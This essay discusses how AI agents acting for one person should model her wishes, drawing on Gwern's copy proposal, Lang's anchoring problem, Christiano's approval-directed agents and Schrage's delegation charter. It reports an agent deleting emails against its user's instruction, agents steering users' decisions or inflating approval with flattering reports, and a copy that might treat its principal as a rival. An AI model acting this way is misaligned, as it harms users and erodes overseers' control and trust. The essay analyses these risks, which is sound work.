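A second model with its own notes could have helped protect Yue's inbox. If compaction had dropped the instruction, the notes might still have contained it. If the agent had the instruction and ignored it, a reminder just before the first deletion might have worked. But repeating the instruction didn't prevent every deletion in the email experiment. A reminder makes a mistake less likely, which may be enough for a draft reply, but the shop should use software that blocks permanent deletions until the manager approves them.

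### Trials with long personal records

None of these agents had a record comparable to the manager's two years of rulings. The trading agents in Project Deal worked from an interview of under ten minutes, the car-negotiating agents from one set of instructions, and Liu's models from a short list of facts about an invented person. The results therefore mostly concern how agents handle brief instructions, and they leave open whether a long history would have prevented the mistakes or added the stale and misleading memories found in the laboratory.

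Studies with longer records have mostly tested only prediction. The models trained on a month of people's phone use, for example, predicted the next actions but didn't carry them out. There seems to be no published field trial in which an agent used years of one person's decisions to act for that person while researchers checked the results against what the person wanted.

Products such as Claude Duet, which watches a user's connected apps all day, could soon make such a trial possible. How often people approve the agent's suggestions would be an unreliable score, because approval can reflect the agent's influence. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked through a realistic statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of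 the time. An agent that saved those choices as the analysts' own preferences would largely be recording its own suggestions.

The shop could get a fairer measure by having the manager rule on a few randomly chosen claims each week before she sees the agent's rulings. Where the two differ, she could compare them and choose which should stand. Her initial rulings would show how well the agent predicts her, and her later choices might show where it had served her intent better than she had. Those choices could still reflect the agent's influence, so the shop should hide which ruling was the agent's.

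## Arguments over whether an agent should copy the person it serves

In most of these trials, a general-purpose assistant worked from a short description of a person. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2025) proposes training a language model to match one person's values, preferences and personality as closely as possible. The person would decide what was worth doing, much as a company's board does, and many copies of the model would do it. They would also screen her messages. Gwern's great-aunt no longer trusts herself with phone calls because of scams, so her daughter screens them, and he worries that he will need similar protection within a few years.

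Copying the person is attractive because an ordinary agent may have aims of its own, or its developer's, that conflict with hers. An agent that shares her values has less reason to work against her. Gwern writes that a person could trust a good enough copy as much as she trusts herself. This might not reassure the refund manager, because a copy of her would also favour customers who threaten bad reviews.

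### Why Gwern wants to retrain the model

Most agents keep the model fixed and put text about the person in its context window. Gwern thinks this can't produce a good copy, partly because a lifetime of emails and reading doesn't fit and a search returns only what matches the query. He also argues that examples in the window mostly help a model pick out something it learned in training. If its training covered nothing like the manager's way of judging claims, more of her rulings won't help much. In his experience, giving a chatbot 100,000 tokens of his own writing doesn't make it write like him.

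He also blames developers for training chatbots to have one agreeable personality that suits the average user. In his view, GPT-3 imitated him better in 2020 than the far more capable GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026. He also argues that time spent correcting a fixed model is largely wasted, because the corrections don't change its weights.

The evidence partly supports him. In the phone-use study, training a model on a person's record helped much more than having it look up the record. But in the lottery experiment, a fixed model learned something from a few past choices in its context window.

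Gwern's alternative is dynamic evaluation, an older technique in which the model keeps training on new text. Each correction from the manager would change the weights, so she shouldn't have to make it twice. He estimates that this costs at least three times as much as running a fixed model. Models can also forget old skills as they learn new material. Gwern thinks bigger models and mixing in a little old data largely solve this, but others still see it as a major obstacle.

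Models often generalize worse from text they trained on than from the same text in the context window. Gwern cites findings that a model trained on "A is B" may not infer "B is A", and that training can fail to teach negations. A refund agent trained on "don't refund gift cards without asking me" might therefore learn to connect gift cards with refunds and miss the "don't". He proposes having the model write paraphrases, questions and comments about each text and training on those as well. This may help, but the shop should still keep the manager's prohibitions outside the model's weights.

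The copy would also ask the person questions, because most days are alike and a log of them soon adds little. Gwern already uses a prompt that has a model think of many questions, write several possible answers to each, and then choose the most interesting question. The manager's copy might ask something that two years of rulings might never show, such as whether she would pay a claim she knew to be dishonest if the customer had just lost his job. Gwern also suggests training several versions of the copy and treating disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Over time, she should get fewer questions, until there are only a few hard ones a day.

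Gwern cites the guarantees for correction methods such as DAgger in support. Those guarantees apply only if the model can represent the person's judgment, and nobody has shown that a model can do this for a whole person. Gwern's prototype would be a fair first test. He plans to train a model on about a gigabyte of his chat logs, essays and notes, then see whether it can turn a one-sentence topic into an essay he would publish without heavy revision. The proposal contains no results yet, and few people have written as much as he has.

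### Objections to making a copy

Critics reject Gwern's claim that a copy is its principal's ally by definition, because some preferences refer to the person who holds them. If the manager wants to stay in charge of refunds, a faithful copy might want to be in charge itself and treat her as a rival. A commenter in the *Guardian Angels* thread on Hacker News jokes that his twin will decide he is an inefficient version of itself who uses too many of its tokens.

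The best reply is that the agent can learn the manager's preferences as facts about her without adopting them, as in an assistance game. But this gives up some of the security Gwern hopes to get from a copy. He expects a copy to ignore malicious instructions, just as a sensible person ignores a phishing email because she doesn't want to send her passwords to a stranger. An agent that knows it works for the manager has to take instructions from her, so an attacker can pretend to be her. However, a true copy would probably have its own weaknesses. One critic points out that an attacker could feed it false information about its personality. The shop would therefore lose little by choosing an agent that knows it isn't the manager.

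Gwern also wants the copy to produce better work than the person would. Critics think that if we could make a model of the person smarter without corrupting its values, we would already have solved most of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

Some improvements are fairly safe. An agent could leave out the manager's random inconsistencies, as a formula fitted to her decisions does, and read a forty-page courier contract that she would skim. Similarly, Gwern could say what he wanted in a piece explaining reinforcement learning to children but lacked the patience to write it, and chatbots could write it for him. He also intends to check what his copy writes. He wants to go from less than one good piece a month to as many as three a day. At three a day, he would have about 160 minutes to review each.

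This answers the objection for work the person can judge. But if the agent redesigned the shop's whole refund policy in a way the manager couldn't follow, she couldn't tell from reviewing it whether it still served her values. Gwern accepts this sort of limit and says a copy probably couldn't oversee millions of superintelligent systems.

Copying may also waste the different strengths of people and models. People tend to be better at setting a direction and handling unfamiliar situations, and models at working quickly on familiar ones. Training a model to resemble its user could make it worse at that familiar work. Gwern can reply that the copy would handle the routine cases and bring the manager the hard ones, and that he wants to amplify people, not reproduce their limits. But he counts beliefs, along with values and personality, as part of what the copy should capture. That would include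 the manager's belief that customers force their zips, which is wrong for the faulty batch. An agent should know that she holds this belief but should not share it.

One suggestion is to make partial copies, each with only the knowledge and authority needed for a single job. The manager's refund agent doesn't need to know her politics or her bank details, and someone who broke into such a limited agent could do less damage. Partial copies also seem more realistic, since no language model has come close to mirroring a person as precisely as the term "digital twin" implies. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* points out that the term comes from industrial engineering, where it means a computational model that precisely mirrors a physical system.

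### When a person's wishes conflict

Someone addicted to online betting may want better odds tonight and also want to stop betting. Both wishes are hers, so an instruction to copy her doesn't settle which one the agent should serve. Gwern would have the agent ask her, but her answer may differ between the middle of a match and the next morning. Some supporters suggest letting each user configure her own agent, which has the same problem because her choices may depend on her state of mind when she makes them.

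Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, examines a closely related question, which he calls the anchoring problem. He imagines an AI adviser that helps people live by their own values. It keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be, and gives advice that should bring the first closer to the second. Suppose a host offers her a meat dish. The adviser reminds her that she wants to be a vegetarian, and she replies that this isn't who she is. Lang gives three possible explanations:

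| Explanation | What she might say | What the adviser should do |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser had her wrong | "I never wanted that" | Correct its models |
| Her values have changed | "I no longer want that" | Update its models |
| She is giving in to temptation, or doesn't know her own mind | Either of these | Question the change before accepting it |

Lang rejects two general policies for an adviser when the person it serves may change her values. The adviser could "drop anchor" and hold to her original values, but it would miss real changes. It could instead "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever she now says she values, but it would go along with every excuse.

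Lang next considers siding with the view the vegetarian has reached by reflection. He draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between wishes that compete and wishes that contradict each other. Someone with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but she can value both. The vegetarian's wishes contradict each other, because the taste of meat counts as a reason when she is hungry but not at all when she thinks about the ethics. Lang would usually favour her reflective view, but not always. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes it is wrong, and an adviser that held him to his considered opinion would have told him to turn Jim in.

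Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user work out together what has happened. The adviser might ask the user what she felt when it gave the advice, or whether she has met equally demanding standards before. She only has to prove that her values have changed, not that the new ones are good. A sudden, large change needs more explanation than a small one. If the conversation doesn't settle the matter, the adviser leaves its models as they are and waits for more evidence.

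This makes sense for an adviser, which can leave a question open because the user still decides. An agent has to pay the claim or refuse it, and if it doesn't update its model of her, it applies her old values. Co-reasoning also favours people who are good at explaining themselves. Lang suggests that a feeling of having betrayed one's integrity is some evidence of a lapse, but people who sincerely leave a religion can have the same feeling.

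Permission makes the problem easier for an agent. Suppose the manager resolves in January to refuse all late claims, and in March she tells the agent to pay one. She may be giving in again, or two months of customers' letters may have convinced her that the rule was too harsh. The agent doesn't need to know which, because the decision is hers. It could remind her of the January rule, ask what has changed, and then do as she says.

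The exception is a rule she made to restrain herself. If she told the agent in January to wait a day before acting on any such request, it should wait. She can still change her mind, but the agent should act only if she wants the same thing the next day. A gambler could put the same delay on raising her betting limit.

A person's values may still be bad. Another commenter on Hacker News asks whether someone could train a copy of a successful scammer, and someone replies that the proposal seems to allow that. Gwern says the user's ethics are not the developer's problem. Lang considers accepting this as a drawback, or having the adviser refuse values far outside ordinary moral debate, but he puts more hope in people's tendency to give up bad values when they examine them. Some would, but a scammer might just become better organized, so the law and other people's rights still have to limit what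 an agent does for the person it serves.

### Serving someone without imitating her

An assistant can know a lot about someone without sharing her personality. Forethought's *Design Sketches* describes tools that would brief a person on the main trade-offs in a decision, or act as a patient coach who asks probing questions and pushes back where that would help. A copy of the person would struggle to push back because it would have the same blind spots.

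One critic of Gwern's proposal adds that a shared assistant personality gives researchers one character to make safe and then adapt to each user. If each person had an agent that copied them, a flaw might exist in only one agent and go unnoticed. Gwern replies that companies design the shared character for their own benefit, first to sell subscriptions and adverts and eventually to replace the user. The worry is reasonable, but a company that sold copies would face similar temptations. Gwern proposes a public benefit corporation controlled by its founders, but users would then depend on the founders instead.

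Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different target in the 2010s. His approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if she considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Suppose an agent finds its overseer's half-finished novel on a full disk and correctly predicts that she will never finish it and would eventually delete it herself. A copy of her might delete the novel now, but an approval-directed agent would predict that she would disapprove and leave the file alone. It would also probably refund the polite customer with the broken zip, where a copy of the manager would offer store credit.

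*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) describes the hope that such an agent wouldn't lie to its supervisors, because they wouldn't want it to, but warns that this sounds much simpler than it is. The essay also separates the goal of building these agents from iterated distillation and amplification, the family of training methods that Christiano hoped would produce them. Someone can therefore support the goal while doubting the method.

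It is hard for the agent to know what the manager would approve of after long thought, because her record mostly contains quick decisions. The agent would have to work out how more thought would change them. It might also raise her rating by influencing her, for instance with a flattering report. Christiano guards against this by defining approval as the rating she would give if the agent hadn't taken the action, so that an action can't gain approval by changing her mind.

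An agent that writes what a shop's manager would probably write to a customer is less likely to send something strange than one that picks the reply with the highest predicted rating. If the second agent considers a thousand possible replies, it will tend to pick one that it has overrated. The shop could combine the two approaches by having an agent propose replies like the manager's and reject any that she would probably disapprove of on reflection.

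### Whether delegation changes the judgment

All these designs treat the person's judgment as fixed, but using an agent might change it. Schrage, in *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent*, argues that every delegated action strengthens some of a person's abilities and weakens others. He builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's 1978 description of self-control as a contest between a person's present and future selves. In Schrage's example, a finance chief clears seventeen of an agent's recommendations after midnight, mostly by clicking "approve". The agent may be perfectly loyal, but it is serving the tired version of her that wants an empty queue rather than the one who set the priorities.

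Schrage's remedy is a charter that the manager writes when she has time to think. Suppose it tells the agent to flag any supplier renewal that raises the price by more than 5%, and at 11 pm she orders it to let one through. The agent records the conflict and shows it to her, without obeying or refusing the order. For important decisions, it then asks her which has changed: an assumption, the measure of success, a constraint or a trade-off. Schrage gives the charter authority because she wrote it calmly and away from temptation. That is a good reason to show it to her again, but she can write a rule calmly and still lack information. When she made the January rule, she hadn't read the letters that arrived in February.

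Schrage also proposes measuring the effect of delegation by storing what the agent proposed, what the person committed to, and what happened. One measure is how often the person accepts a proposal unchanged, and another is how far the outcome departs from the person's plan. If the finance chief revises one recommendation in seventeen, she defers 94% of the time, which Schrage says could mean that she has stopped paying attention or that she rightly trusts a good agent.

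He predicts that over the next decade, people who use agents to avoid deliberating will defer more and more, while reporting that they are more satisfied and more productive. The paper has no data to test this forecast. Gwern expects the reverse, that users of his copies would spend their time on difficult and meaningful questions. Both outcomes are plausible. The manager might think harder about the few claims she still sees, or she might understand ordinary customers less well because she no longer reads their emails.

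Anthropic's experiment with professional analysts shows that an agent can influence a decision while a person is working with it. But Schrage's claim is about lasting change, and to test it, researchers would have to observe how people decide after they stop working with the agent.

Lasting change would also make the agent's accuracy hard to interpret. If it matches 68% of the manager's rulings in its first month and 78% a year later, it may have learned more about her, or she may have begun to rule more as it does. Lang raises a similar worry that a user who believes an adviser's false description of her values may start to live by it, and so make it true.

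A chain with many managers could test whether delegating to an agent changes their judgment. It would give the agent to a random half of them while the rest kept ruling on claims themselves. After a year, both groups would rule again, without help, on the same set of past claims. If the first group's rulings had moved further towards the agent's than the second group's, delegation would have changed their judgment. The change might be for the better, for example if the agent treated polite and threatening customers alike and the managers had started to do the same.
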